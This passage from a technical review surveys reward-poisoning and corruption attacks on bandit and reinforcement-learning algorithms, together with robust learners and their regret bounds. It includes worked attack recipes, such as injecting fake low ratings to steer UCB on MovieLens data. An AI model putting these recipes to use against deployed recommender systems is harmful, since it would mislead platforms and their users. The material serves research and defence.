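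In a second experiment, the best arm led the next one by 0.2 instead of 0.05. Both phased elimination and the selection methods had sublinear regret at all four budgets, while the multi-layer race again failed at a budget of 9,000.

Wang and colleagues consider the selection methods' success at large budgets consistent with their theory, but the theorems give no useful limit on regret at those budgets. With ten arms and 200,000 rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for phased elimination exceeds the number of rounds once the budget passes about 140, and the bound for selection with Exp3.P does so at about 340. Even with a known budget of 9,000, K × C_pull is 90,000, the same loss as pulling the worst arm in every round.

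The choice of attack probably explains part of the gap between these results and the bounds. Jun and colleagues designed the attack to steer UCB towards a randomly chosen target, not to exploit the weak points of elimination or the selection step. An attacker who knew which algorithm it faced could save its budget for the phases in which the learner allows for the least corruption. The new algorithms withstood a standard attack better than those designed for a weak adversary, but the experiments did not measure the worst case that the theorems describe.

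## Linear rewards and reinforcement learning (2020–2026)

In a K-armed bandit, the reward of one arm carries no information about the others, so a site with 10,000 advertisements has to try each of them many times. A linear bandit avoids this by describing each arm with a vector x of d known features, such as an advertisement's topic and format. The arm's mean reward is

x·θ = x₁θ₁ + … + x_dθ_d,

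where the weights θ are the same for all arms and unknown to the learner. Clicks on one sports advertisement then help to predict clicks on another. The K-armed bandit is the special case in which every arm has one feature of its own, so all the feature vectors are perpendicular.

The standard learner, LinUCB, estimates θ by least squares with a small penalty on large weights. It predicts each arm's reward from this estimate, adds a bonus that is larger for features unlike those it has already tried, and chooses the arm with the highest total. Its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of arms.

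Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, showed that a strong adversary can steer standard linear learners toward a target arm. In their model, the features describe the user and each arm has its own weights, as when a news site predicts clicks on each article from what it knows about the reader. The attacker replaces the reward of every non-target arm with mean-zero noise. Because all clean mean rewards are positive, the target has the highest mean reward after the attack, and the total corruption is o(T) against any no-regret learner. LinUCB chooses non-target arms only on the order of log² T times. Garcelon and colleagues chose this attack over a version of Liu and Shroff's ACE to avoid the weak point in ACE's proof.

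This attack works as it does in a K-armed bandit, because changing one article's rewards affects only the learner's estimates for that article. When all arms share the same weights, changing one arm's reward also changes the estimates for the others, which can prevent an attacker from promoting some arms.

### Targets that no linear reward can make best

Suppose there are two features and three arms. Arm A has features (1, 0), arm B has (0, 1), and the target arm has (½, ½). The target's mean reward is (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, the average of the other two means, so no choice of weights θ makes it strictly best.

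LinUCB never chooses this target, however much an attacker alters the rewards. Its estimate for the target is always the average of its estimates for A and B, and the target's bonus is always smaller than the average of their bonuses, so in every round A or B has a higher total than the target. An ordinary UCB learner ignores the features and treats the three arms as unrelated, so an attacker can make it choose the target, as with any no-regret learner in an unstructured problem.

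An attacker cannot make LinUCB choose the arm between A and B, but can still make its regret high. Suppose the true weights are (0.8, 0.4), so the mean rewards are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for the arm between them. If the attacker shows a reward of 0 whenever LinUCB pulls A, the weights look like (0, 0.4). LinUCB then settles on B and loses 0.4 per round, twice the 0.2 it would lose on the middle arm.

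### The attackability condition for linear bandits

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found a general condition. They call a problem attackable with respect to a target arm if, for every no-regret learner, some attack with total corruption o(T) makes that learner choose the target in all but o(T) rounds, with high probability. To test this, one looks for false weights θ′ that favour the target by the largest possible margin ε:

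maximise ε over θ′, subject to

- x_target·θ′ = x_target·θ,
- x_target·θ′ ≥ x·θ′ + ε for every other arm x,
- length of θ′ ≤ 1.

The equality gives the target the same mean under the false weights as under the true ones, so the attacker can leave the target's rewards unchanged. The inequality makes the target best under the false weights, and the length limit keeps altered rewards on the same scale as clean ones. The problem is attackable exactly when the largest ε, written ε*, is positive.

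Without the length limit, this condition fails for a target with a positive mean exactly when some weighted average of the other arms' feature vectors equals the target's vector multiplied by a factor of at least 1. In the example above, the average of A's and B's vectors equals the target's vector, so the factor is 1 and ε* is 0.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which the factor is 2. The target has features (0, 1), the second and third arms have (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true weights are (1, 1), so the means are 1, 3 and 1. Keeping the target's mean at 1 fixes the second weight at 1. If the first weight is a, the other arms have means of 2 + a and 2 − a. At least one is 2 or more, so the target cannot be best. Without the third arm, the attacker could choose a = −2, which lowers the second arm's mean to 0 and makes the target best.

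The attacker could again promote a different arm. The false weights (−1, 0) leave the third arm's mean at 1 and lower the others to 0 and −1. The third arm has the same clean mean as the protected target, so the learner loses 2 per round, as much as if the original attack had succeeded.

When ε* is positive, the proof applies to every no-regret learner. As in the oracle attack, the attacker shows the learner rewards generated by θ′ whenever it pulls a non-target arm, so it pulls such arms only o(T) times.

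If ε* is zero or negative, it is enough to find one no-regret learner that resists the attack, and Wang and colleagues show that LinUCB is one. If LinUCB chose the target in nearly all rounds, the many clean rewards from the target would outweigh the o(T) corruption, so LinUCB would estimate the target's mean accurately. Its bonus for the target would also shrink faster than those for the rarely chosen arms. LinUCB could then keep choosing the target only if its estimated weights made the target strictly best, and no such weights exist.

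Many practical problems are attackable. If all feature vectors have the same length, as they do after a common preprocessing step, any target with a positive mean reward is attackable. The attacker can use false weights that point in the same direction as the target's feature vector, because no other vector of that length is as closely aligned with those weights. Wang and colleagues scaled all feature vectors to length 1 in their simulations and redrew each problem until it was attackable, so they tested the attacks but not the protection that unattackable problems have.

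An attacker who doesn't know θ can first measure the target's mean reward. In this opening stage, the attacker shows the learner rewards from a made-up problem in which the target is best, and records the target's clean rewards as the learner pulls it. The attacker then runs the test with the measured mean and starts the main attack if ε* is positive. Against LinUCB, total corruption is lowest, at order T^(3/4), when the opening stage lasts about √T rounds. Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues, withstands corruption of up to about √T. Against it, the opening stage must be shorter, about T^(2/5) rounds, and total corruption is of order T^(4/5), or about 63,000 over the same million rounds. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a single attack of this kind can steer every no-regret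 learner in an attackable problem.

### Linear Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, an action affects both the immediate reward and the situation the learner faces next. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities between states. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. A policy prescribes an action for every state and step. In a linear MDP, the mean reward and the transition probabilities are linear in a known vector of d features, φ(s, a), for state s and action a. An action's Q-value, the expected total reward from taking that action and then following a given policy, is also linear in these features.

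Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extended the attackability condition to linear MDPs. The attacker sees each state, action and reward, and can alter the reward before the learner sees it. The aim is to make the learner follow a target policy π† in all but o(T) episodes with o(T) total corruption. If θ_h denotes the true reward weights at step h, the test is to

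maximise ε over false weights θ†₁, …, θ†_H, subject to

- Q†_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†_h(s, a) + ε,
- φ(s, π†(s))·θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s))·θ_h,
- length of θ†_h ≤ √d,

for every step h, every state s that the target policy can reach at that step, and every action a other than π†(s). Here Q†_h is the Q-value under the false rewards. In words, the target action must beat every alternative by at least ε wherever the target policy goes, its own rewards must stay the same, and the false weights must not be too large. With H = 1, this is the condition for linear bandits.

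When episodes have more than one step, an attack can fail even if every state-action pair has its own feature. Suppose each episode starts in state A or B with equal probability, and observed rewards must lie between 0 and 1. In A, the target policy receives 0.5 and moves to state C, where the reward is 0. In B, it receives 0 and moves to state D, where the reward is 1. If another action in A also leads to D, the attacker can reduce that action's immediate reward to 0, but its total reward is still 1, compared with 0.5 for the target action. To prevent this, the attacker would have to alter the rewards in D, which the target policy visits in half of all episodes, so the total corruption would be linear in T.

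Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues again show that the attack works on every no-regret learner when ε* is positive. However, the condition compares actions only in states the target policy can reach, and it evaluates a deviation as if the learner returned to the target policy immediately. A deviation may lead to a state the target policy never reaches, where an action other than the target policy's gives a higher reward. The target policy might then not be the best policy under the false rewards, so a positive ε* alone does not quite guarantee that the attack succeeds.

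The result for robust problems covers only one learner, LSVI-UCB, the counterpart of LinUCB for linear MDPs. It estimates Q-values by regression and adds a bonus for unfamiliar features. The detailed proof covers negative ε*. When ε* is 0, the argument covers only attacks of the form described by the test. In both cases, a problem that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call intrinsically robust may still be vulnerable if the operator runs a different no-regret learner.

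They tested the condition on three simulated control tasks. The target policies made a running robot (Half-Cheetah) run backwards, a car (MountainCar) climb the wrong hill and a pendulum stay horizontal. They trained a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear, since none of the three is a linear MDP. They collected 100 of the resulting environments predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust, and ran attacks of up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction, judged by whether the attacker's cumulative corruption levelled off and whether the learner adopted the target behaviour.

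| Task | Predicted vulnerable: corruption levelled off | Predicted vulnerable: target adopted | Predicted robust: corruption kept growing | Predicted robust: target not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were usually right, but they depend on the learned features. Because training is random, the same task can be vulnerable with the features from one run and robust with those from another. An operator therefore cannot conclude from such a test that the task itself is safe. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also say that their guarantee may not carry over to the original environment. In the robust environments, the attacks they tried usually did not succeed within 20,000 episodes, but a better attack might.

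### Giving uncertain observations less weight

Low regret is not guaranteed even when one target is protected, so linear learners need their own defences. Ordinary LinUCB tolerates a little corruption. Wang and colleagues show that a total corruption of C_pull adds regret of order C_pull × √T, so regret stays sublinear only if C_pull grows more slowly than √T. With a million rounds, a total corruption of 1,000 already makes this bound useless.

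The problem is that LinUCB's estimate depends heavily on observations with unusual features. Let V be the sum of the matrices xxᵀ over past observations, plus the penalty term, and define the uncertainty of an arm with features x as u = √(xᵀV⁻¹x). For perpendicular arms, u is about 1/√n after n pulls. LinUCB's prediction error for any arm is at most that arm's uncertainty multiplied by a number of order

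√d + the sum of |alteration| × u over all altered rounds.

The √d allows for random noise. If the attacker alters rewards while the uncertainty is still close to 1, the sum is about C_pull, which can be far larger than √d.

He and colleagues, whose 2022 paper also contains the general lower bound on robustness to a strong adversary, solved this with a weighted version of LinUCB. Each observation enters the regression with weight

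w = min(1, √d / (C_pull × u)),

where C_pull is the budget the learner should withstand. With ten features and a budget of 100, an observation with an uncertainty of 1 gets a weight of about 0.03, and one with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets about 0.32. Observations count fully once the uncertainty is below about 0.03.

An altered reward now affects the error by at most |alteration| × w × u. The choice of w limits this to at most |alteration| × √d / C_pull, so the alterations together contribute at most √d, the same order as random noise.

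The disadvantage is slower learning from down-weighted observations, but a short calculation shows that this is affordable. A standard inequality for linear regression limits the sum of w × u² over all rounds to order d log T. In a down-weighted round, w × u² equals u × √d / C_pull, so the uncertainties in all such rounds add up to at most order √d × C_pull × log T. The regret in each round is at most of order √d × u, so these rounds add about d × C_pull × log T in total. The fully weighted rounds add the usual d√T. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is therefore

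d√T + d × C_pull.

With ten features, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, both terms are 10,000, ignoring constants. Robust Phase Elimination, an earlier algorithm for a known budget, has a corruption term of order d^(3/2) × C_pull, or about 32,000.

No learner can improve on this order in general. Bogunovic and colleagues proved in 2021 that regret of order d × C_pull is unavoidable, even if the learner knows the budget. Their example uses d perpendicular arms, so the factor d arises for the same reason as the factor K in K-armed problems. The d√T term is unavoidable even without corruption.

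### Weak and strong corruption in linear bandits

Liu, Tajdini and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, showed that a weak adversary adds regret of order only √d × C_max, compared with d × C_pull for a strong one. Their algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the one before:

1. The learner computes a probability distribution over the surviving arms, called an optimal design, that keeps the largest uncertainty of any arm as low as possible.
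2. In every round of the phase, it draws an arm independently from this distribution.
3. At the end, it estimates θ by least squares and drops every arm whose predicted reward is clearly below the highest. The margin allows for random noise and for corruption.

The difference between the two adversaries appears in the estimate. Suppose a phase has m rounds and G is the average of xxᵀ under the design. If the adversary alters the reward by c in a round in which the learner draws an arm with features x, the estimate for an arm with features b changes by

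(c/m) × bᵀG⁻¹x.

For an optimal design, the factor bᵀG⁻¹x never exceeds d in size. A strong adversary can wait for draws in which the factor is near d, so a budget of C_pull can move the estimate by d × C_pull / m. A weak adversary must choose its corruption before the draw, and the average size of the factor is at most √d, so it moves the estimate by only about √d × C_max / m, apart from random variation. The error can distort the learner's choices for the next 2m rounds, so the extra regret per phase is proportional to d × C_pull for the strong adversary and √d × C_max for the weak one.

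With perpendicular arms, the factor is d when the learner draws arm b and 0 otherwise. It averages 1, so a weak adversary adds regret of order C_max, as in the K-armed results for Tsallis-INF and BARBAT. The factor √d appears only for larger sets of arms, where a lower bound by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) shows it is unavoidable.

The random draw in the second step is essential. Earlier elimination algorithms also computed an optimal design, but used it to fix how many times to pull each arm. If the order of the pulls is also fixed, a weak adversary can predict every choice and alter only the chosen arm, so C_max equals C_pull. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has regret of at least order d√T + d × C_max. This also rules out the better rate for He and colleagues' weighted LinUCB, which is deterministic, although it is optimal against a strong adversary.

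The learner must know the budget to set the elimination margin. It can aim for either rate by choosing the corresponding margin, and Liu and colleagues show that both rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

#### Model error as corruption

A learner that tolerates corruption can also tolerate rewards that are not exactly linear, because the difference between the true mean and the linear prediction acts like corruption. Liu and colleagues assume that the linear model's error for an action is at most ρ times the gap between that action's mean reward and the best action's, so the model must be accurate for good actions but may be poor for bad ones.

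If the learner's regret is R, the total model error it encounters is at most ρR. Treating this error as corruption gives, ignoring constants and logarithms,

R ≤ d√T + d × ρR.

If ρ is at most 1/(2d), the last term is at most half of R, so R is at most 2d√T. The learner therefore has the usual regret and does not need to know ρ. This argument resembles the self-bounding argument for Tsallis-INF, since a learner that makes few mistakes also encounters little error.

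Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm for linear bandits that tolerates ρ up to order 1/√d, and they showed that sublinear regret is impossible when ρ is much larger. The general argument also extends to linear MDPs whose transition probabilities are only approximately linear. In that setting, ρ can be of order 1/(dH), and regret is of order √(d³H²T).

### Linear rewards that are themselves adversarial

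So far, the true weights θ have been fixed. In an adversarial linear bandit, they can change in every round, and regret compares the learner with the best fixed arm over the whole run. A strong adversary can also corrupt the observed rewards. One cannot treat this corruption as another change in the weights, because it depends on which arm the learner drew and need not be linear in the features.

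Liu and colleagues first studied this combination. Against a weak adversary, their regret bound had the same order as for fixed weights, d√T + √d × C_max. Against a strong adversary, it was √(d³T) + d × C_pull. With 100 features and a million rounds, the first term of the strong-adversary bound is 1,000,000, equal to the number of rounds, so the guarantee was uninformative even without corruption. By comparison, d√T is 100,000. They left open whether d√T + d × C_pull was possible.

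In October 2026, Di and Gu proved that it is. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, belongs to the same follow-the-regularised-leader family as Exp3 and Tsallis-INF. As with Exp3, a strong adversary can exploit rare draws, and in a linear bandit each of these also affects the estimates for other arms. The usual estimate of arm i's reward after drawing arm j is

(x_iᵀG⁻¹x_j) × observed reward,

where G is the average of xxᵀ under the learner's current probabilities. If the learner rarely draws arm j, this factor can be large even when it often draws arm i.

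Di and Gu give each arm a number r, called its radius, which is at least 1 and never decreases. They divide the factor by the radius of the drawn arm:

k(i, j) = x_iᵀG⁻¹x_j / r_j.

They also divide each arm's contribution to G by its radius. The two changes cancel on average, so the estimate is still unbiased when nobody corrupts the rewards. If the radii are large enough that x_iᵀG⁻¹x_i is at most r_i² for every arm i, then |k(i, j)| is at most r_i, whichever arm j the learner draws. Altering the observed reward by c therefore changes arm i's estimate by at most |c| × r_i. A further adjustment, which makes the observed reward count exactly once in the learner's own average, raises this limit to 3|c| × r_i.

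Because the radii never decrease, the total damage to an arm's estimate is at most 3C_pull times its final radius. The learner compensates by giving each arm a bonus equal to its radius times a coefficient, which is 3C_pull plus a term for random error in the estimates. This protects good arms that an attacker has made look bad. The bonuses add little regret because an arm's radius grows mainly when the learner rarely draws it. Over the whole run, the increases in radius, weighted by the learner's probabilities, add up to order d log(dT), which leads to the corruption term of d × C_pull.

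For perpendicular arms, the new estimate is essentially the same as Exp3's, and the radius is at least 1 divided by the arm's lowest probability so far. In this case, the method closely resembles Yang and colleagues' ExpRb, which also gives an arm extra credit when its probability reaches a new low. The new part is how the learner chooses radii for arms that share features. In each round, it solves an optimisation problem to choose the radii and its probabilities together.

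The table summarises the best known orders when the learner knows the budget, ignoring logarithms.

| Clean rewards | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | d√T + √d × C_max (Liu and colleagues) | d√T + d × C_pull (He and colleagues) |
| Weights chosen by an adversary | d√T + √d × C_max (Liu and colleagues) | d√T + d × C_pull (Di and Gu) |

All four match the known lower bounds, so adversarial weights are no harder than fixed ones at this level of precision. However, the constants in Di and Gu's theorem are large. With ten features, 20 arms, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the bound without corruption is about 1.8 million, while the most a learner could lose is 2 million. Each unit of corruption adds about 1,100 to the bound.

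There is also no efficient algorithm that achieves the new rate for general sets of arms. For K arms, the bound is of order √(dT log K) + d × C_pull, and CRW-FTRL has to maintain a probability for each arm. If the learner can choose any point in a continuous region, Di and Gu cover the region with a fine grid. This barely worsens the bound, which depends on K only through log K, but with ten features and a million rounds the grid may need about 10⁶³ points. Liu and colleagues' algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its regret bound is d³√T + d^(5/2) × C_pull. With ten features, its corruption term is about 32 times the optimal one, and its other term is 100 times as large.

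### Heavy-tailed noise, similar arms and reinforcement learning

Corruption is harder to handle when uncorrupted rewards can also be extreme, as with financial returns. In *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, Tani and Futami (2026) allow noise with infinite variance, assuming only that the average of |noise|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. Their learner uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a single extreme reward has limited influence. The learner also gives less weight to observations with high uncertainty, as He and colleagues' method does.

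When the learner knows the budget and the size of the noise, its regret is of order

d × T^(1/p) + d × T^((2−p)/(2p)) × C_pull.

With p = 2, this is again d√T + d × C_pull. With p = 1.5 and a million rounds, both terms are ten times as large. An earlier method by Yu and colleagues (2025) required finite variance and repeatedly solved an optimisation problem over all past data. Tani and Futami's update takes the same time in every round. They also give versions with sublinear regret guarantees for learners that do not know the budget or the size of the noise.

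Arms can also share information without being linear. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* considers continuous choices such as prices, where similar arms have similar mean rewards. The difficulty depends on a number z, which measures how fast the number of small regions needed to cover the nearly best arms grows as the regions shrink. With a known budget, the learner widens its confidence intervals by C_pull/n, as in K-armed elimination, and its regret against a strong adversary is of order

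T^((z+1)/(z+2)) + C_pull^(1/(z+1)) × T^(z/(z+1)).

For z = 1, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, these terms are 10,000 and about 32,000. A matching lower bound shows that the corruption term is unavoidable. A limit similar to He and colleagues' also applies here to learners that do not know the budget.

In reinforcement learning, Lykouris and colleagues (2021) and Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022) developed learners that tolerate corruption over multi-step episodes. Ye and colleagues (2023) extended uncertainty weighting to MDPs and to rewards that are nonlinear in the features. Liu and colleagues also use their method for MDPs that are only approximately linear.

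## Attackers with less access, and the defences this allows (2020–2026)

In the standard model, a strong adversary sees every choice and can rewrite any reward before the learner reads it. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that few real attackers have such access. A restaurant's rival, for example, cannot overwrite the ratings that thousands of diners submit to an app, but can open fake accounts and review any restaurant, whether or not the app recommended it. The standard model therefore gives attackers too much control over genuine feedback and too little freedom to add fake feedback. Some restrictions on the attacker protect ordinary learners, while others make little difference.

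### Arms that can change only their own rewards

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies a setting in which each arm has an owner who can change only that arm's reward. For example, a restaurant on a review site can offer discounts to earn better ratings, but it cannot change its competitors' ratings. Each owner has a budget B for changing the reward and wants the learner to choose their arm as often as possible.

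Raising an arm's rewards takes far more corruption than lowering a competitor's. When an attacker lowers the best arm's average, the learner stops pulling that arm, so few clean rewards arrive to correct the error. But if an arm raises its own average, the learner pulls it more often, and every pull adds a clean reward that brings the average back down. To keep up with a best arm that leads by Δ, the arm has to add about Δ per pull. It can do this in advance by inflating its early rewards, or all at once if rewards are unbounded, but the total corruption still grows in proportion to its pulls.

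The proof for UCB follows the same reasoning. Suppose the bonus is 3σ√(ln T / n), and the learner has pulled an arm with gap Δ more than 3B/Δ times and more than 81σ² ln T / Δ² times. The manipulation then adds less than Δ/3 to the arm's average, and the bonus is also less than Δ/3. As in UCB's usual proof, the learner then chooses the arm again only after an unlikely chance error in the averages, so the expected number of pulls is at most

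max(3B/Δ, 81σ² ln T / Δ²) + 3.

With means of 0.9 and 0.6 and a million rounds, the worse arm gets at most about 3,100 pulls for any budget up to 310. A budget of 1,000 allows 10,000 pulls, giving a clean regret of 3,000. By contrast, in the same example, an attacker who could lower the better arm's rewards made UCB's regret linear by erasing about 51 clicks.

Feng and colleagues prove that UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling all have regret of order max(B, K ln T), where B is now the total budget of the suboptimal arms. The learner does not need to know B. The bound also covers a single attacker who alters all the suboptimal arms in any way, so the learner is protected because nobody lowers the best arm's rewards. The bound is better than BARBAR's by a factor of K, but BARBAR also withstands attacks on the best arm.

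Against UCB, an arm does best to spend its whole budget for inflating rewards the first time the learner pulls it, whatever the other arms do. If rewards cannot exceed 1, the arm should raise every reward to 1 until the budget runs out. This holds even though early pulls use up the arm's exploration bonus while its rivals still have theirs. When all suboptimal arms follow this strategy and the gaps are fixed, regret grows in proportion to the total budget.

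Feng and colleagues simulated three Gaussian arms with means of 5, 8 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1 over 10,000 rounds. Regret rose roughly linearly with the budget for all three algorithms, and Thompson sampling did best. Giving the best arm a budget as well made little difference, because the learner pulls it so often that any manipulation is soon diluted.

### Attacks without seeing the learner's choices

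The attacks on ε-greedy and Thompson sampling described earlier alter a reward only when the learner pulls a non-target arm. An attacker who cannot see the choices would have to corrupt every round to imitate them. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, found a much cheaper method, which puts all the corruption at the start:

1. For C₁ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0. All arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying each of them and records many zeros for the best arm.
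2. For C₂ rounds, the attacker shows a reward of 1 for the target and 0 for every other arm.
3. The attacker then stops.

Lowering only the best arm's rewards in the first phase would work less well, because the learner would stop pulling that arm before recording enough zeros from it.

Suppose UCB uses a bonus of √(ln T / n) and the target's mean is μ. If an arm has been pulled ln T / μ² times and every reward was zero, its average is 0 and its bonus is μ. With high probability, the target's average plus bonus stays above μ, and UCB never returns to the other arms. Xu and colleagues tested this on two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds, with C₁ = 34 and C₂ = 66. By the end of the first phase, the better arm had about 17 zeros, which put its average plus bonus at about 0.80. UCB almost never pulled it again, although the attacker had corrupted just 100 rounds. Corrupting 100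 rounds was also enough against Thompson sampling, while the attack on ε-greedy used 300.

Against UCB and Thompson sampling, the attack corrupts on the order of K log T / μ² rounds. Against ε-greedy with a fixed exploration rate ε, it corrupts on the order of Tε/μ + K rounds, up to logarithmic factors, because the early zeros have to outweigh all the clean rewards from later exploration. With ε = T^(−1/3), this is about 10,000/μ over a million rounds. An attacker who does not know μ can prolong the first phase while estimating μ without changing the order of the number of corrupted rounds.

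Xu and colleagues also give a condition that is sufficient for an algorithm to be vulnerable. They call an algorithm mean-based if it satisfies three requirements:

- Its probabilities depend only on each arm's average reward and number of pulls.
- A higher average never lowers an arm's probability.
- If an arm does not have the highest average, extra pulls never raise its probability.

Every mean-based algorithm with sublinear regret on clean rewards has linear expected regret on some problem with a sublinear number of corrupted rounds. During the second phase, the learner cannot distinguish the attack from a problem in which the target really gives a reward of 1 and the other arms give 0. To have low regret in that problem, it must move to the target quickly. By the third phase, the best arm has returned so many zeros that its average stays well below the target's. A learner that rarely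 pulls a clearly worse arm on clean rewards will also rarely pull the best arm here, so it never collects enough rewards to correct its mistake.

The theorem does not rule out a defence against an attacker whose budget is known, because UCB is still mean-based when its bonus is widened to allow for that budget.

Xu and colleagues note that Exp3, which is not mean-based, resists the attack. An attacker who does not see the learner's choices is a weak adversary, so Exp3's clean regret is at most R_T + 2C_max. With two arms and 50,000 rounds, R_T is about 370, and corrupting 100 rounds raises the bound to about 570. If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, Exp3 pulls the worse arm at most 5,700 times on average, whereas UCB pulled it in nearly every round.

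### Attacks that must pass a statistical test

Some attacks are easy to notice, such as the one on UCB that changed a single reward by more than sixteen standard deviations. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose an automatic check based on a test for the consistency of rainfall records. After every pull, the learner computes an interval around the arm's average with half-width β(n), where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled and β is the function that Jun and colleagues' attacker uses. If the rewards are clean, then with probability at least 1 − δ every interval contains its arm's true mean. The learner raises an alarm if the intervals of some arm have no point in common, so the probability of a false alarm is at most δ.

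This limits how far an attacker can move an average. Suppose the first pull shows a reward of r. That arm's average cannot fall below r − β(1) − β(n) without an alarm, and β(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. If r − β(1) is above the target's mean, the arm keeps looking better than the target. The attacker could raise the target's rewards instead, but the cost would grow in proportion to the target's pulls, as it does for Feng and colleagues' arms. In this case, any undetected attack on UCB or ε-greedy fails with high probability. If r − β(1) is below the target's mean, Wang and colleagues give an attack that passes the test and succeeds with high probability at a cost of order log T.

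The first rewards of the other arms do not matter because the attacker already has r to compare them with. The attacker subtracts the same large amount from every reward of those arms, starting with their first pull, so their observed rewards are much lower but stay consistent.

With ten Gaussian arms, a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 0.36. If the first arm's mean is 0.3 above the target's, its first reward is low enough for the attack in about 73% of runs, compared with about 8% if the difference is 0.5.

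The protection depends on the attacker not knowing how much to subtract from the first reward. An attacker who knows the means can pass the test with the oracle attack, which subtracts the same amount every time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the crude attack by Rangi and colleagues passes even if the attacker doesn't know the means, because it produces only zeros. Wang and colleagues also construct a learner that has logarithmic regret, yet stealthy attacks on it almost always succeed.

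In their simulations with 10 and 30 Gaussian arms, the test usually detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB but did not detect the stealthy attack. They do not study what the learner should do after an alarm, so the test alone does not guarantee low regret. Genuine changes in click rates over time could also trigger false alarms.

### Fake records

Zeng and colleagues study an attacker who cannot change or delete genuine records but can add false ones for any arm. The false rewards must lie in the valid range, and the learner treats them like any others. Against UCB, the attacker waits until an arm has N = ln T / δ₀² pulls, where δ₀ is a parameter it chooses. It then adds enough records with the lowest possible reward to bring the arm's average below ℓ, a cautious estimate of the target's mean. If the genuine average is m and the lowest reward is r_min, this takes

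N × (m − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min)

records. For example, if an arm has 346 ratings with an average of 0.8 and ℓ is 0.2, the attacker needs about 1,040 zeros.

UCB then avoids the arm until about round exp(Nδ₀²), which for this N is the end of the run. The attacker therefore uses on the order of log T fake records per arm, multiplied by a factor that grows as the target's mean approaches the lowest reward. If a large batch would attract attention, the attacker can split it into smaller ones, adding each new batch before the learner would return to the arm, and the total number of records stays of the same order. Zeng and colleagues prove similar results for Thompson sampling and ε-greedy.

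The main theorem requires the target's mean to exceed the lowest reward by more than 3β(1) + 3σδ₀. With ten arms and binary ratings, 3β(1) alone is about 5.4 when δ = 0.05, so the condition cannot hold. Zeng and colleagues remark that a weaker condition is enough, in which the target's average at the time of the injection exceeds the lowest reward by a margin that shrinks as the learner collects more data on the target.

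They tested the attack with data from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In each of 20 runs, UCB chose among ten films with binary ratings, and the attacker promoted the least popular one. Over a million rounds, UCB chose that film 99.68% of the time, whether the attacker added the fake records all at once or in batches of at most ten. UCB chose each of the other nine films about 346 times before the attack, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%. When the attacker added the same fake records at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time.

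Attacking Thompson sampling took far fewer fake records in a test with ten simulated arms and little noise. An average of about 18 made it choose the worst arm 99.99% of the time over a million rounds.

The learner in these experiments accepts every record, but real platforms may filter or audit them. Genuine ratings of items the learner did not recommend would also dilute the fake ones. If such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may need a number of fake records proportional to T.

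Dilution matters most when the attacker can add records only before the learner starts, the case studied in *Beyond Reward Suppression*. If the target's mean is close to the lowest possible reward, the fake top ratings have to outweigh genuine feedback for the whole run. Keeping the target's average reward at ρ above the minimum until round T takes about ρT fake top ratings. The attacker also needs about 9σ² ln T / ρ² low ratings for each other arm to keep its bonus below ρ. With ρ chosen to minimise the total, the attack needs on the order of T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) fake ratings.

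With ten arms, binary ratings and a million rounds, this comes to about 124,000 fake records, two thirds of them top ratings for the target. If existing data show that the target's mean is about 0.5, the attacker can succeed with about 1,100 fake low ratings for the other arms and none for the target.

*Beyond Reward Suppression* cites research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. This is evidence that people pay for false feedback, but not that anyone has used it to steer a bandit algorithm. The papers on these attacks rely on simulations, some with real ratings data, and none documents an attack on a deployed bandit system.

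### Medians against attacks at random times

If an attacker can corrupt only a limited share of the rewards and cannot choose when, the learner can use medians instead of averages. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker gets a chance to attack in each round with probability ρ, whichever arm the learner pulls. The attacker can then change the reward by any amount, based on everything that has happened so far.

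UCB remains vulnerable if it uses the median reward instead of the average. With probability ρ, the attacker can replace the reward from the first pull of the best arm with an enormous negative one. This single observation is then the arm's median, so UCB never pulls the arm again. Guan and colleagues therefore make the learner pull every arm about b log t times by round t, where b is a constant. Corrupted rewards are then very likely to be a minority of each arm's observations, so they cannot move the median arbitrarily far. The ε-greedy algorithm already explores enough at random, so it needs only the median and a suitable exploration rate.

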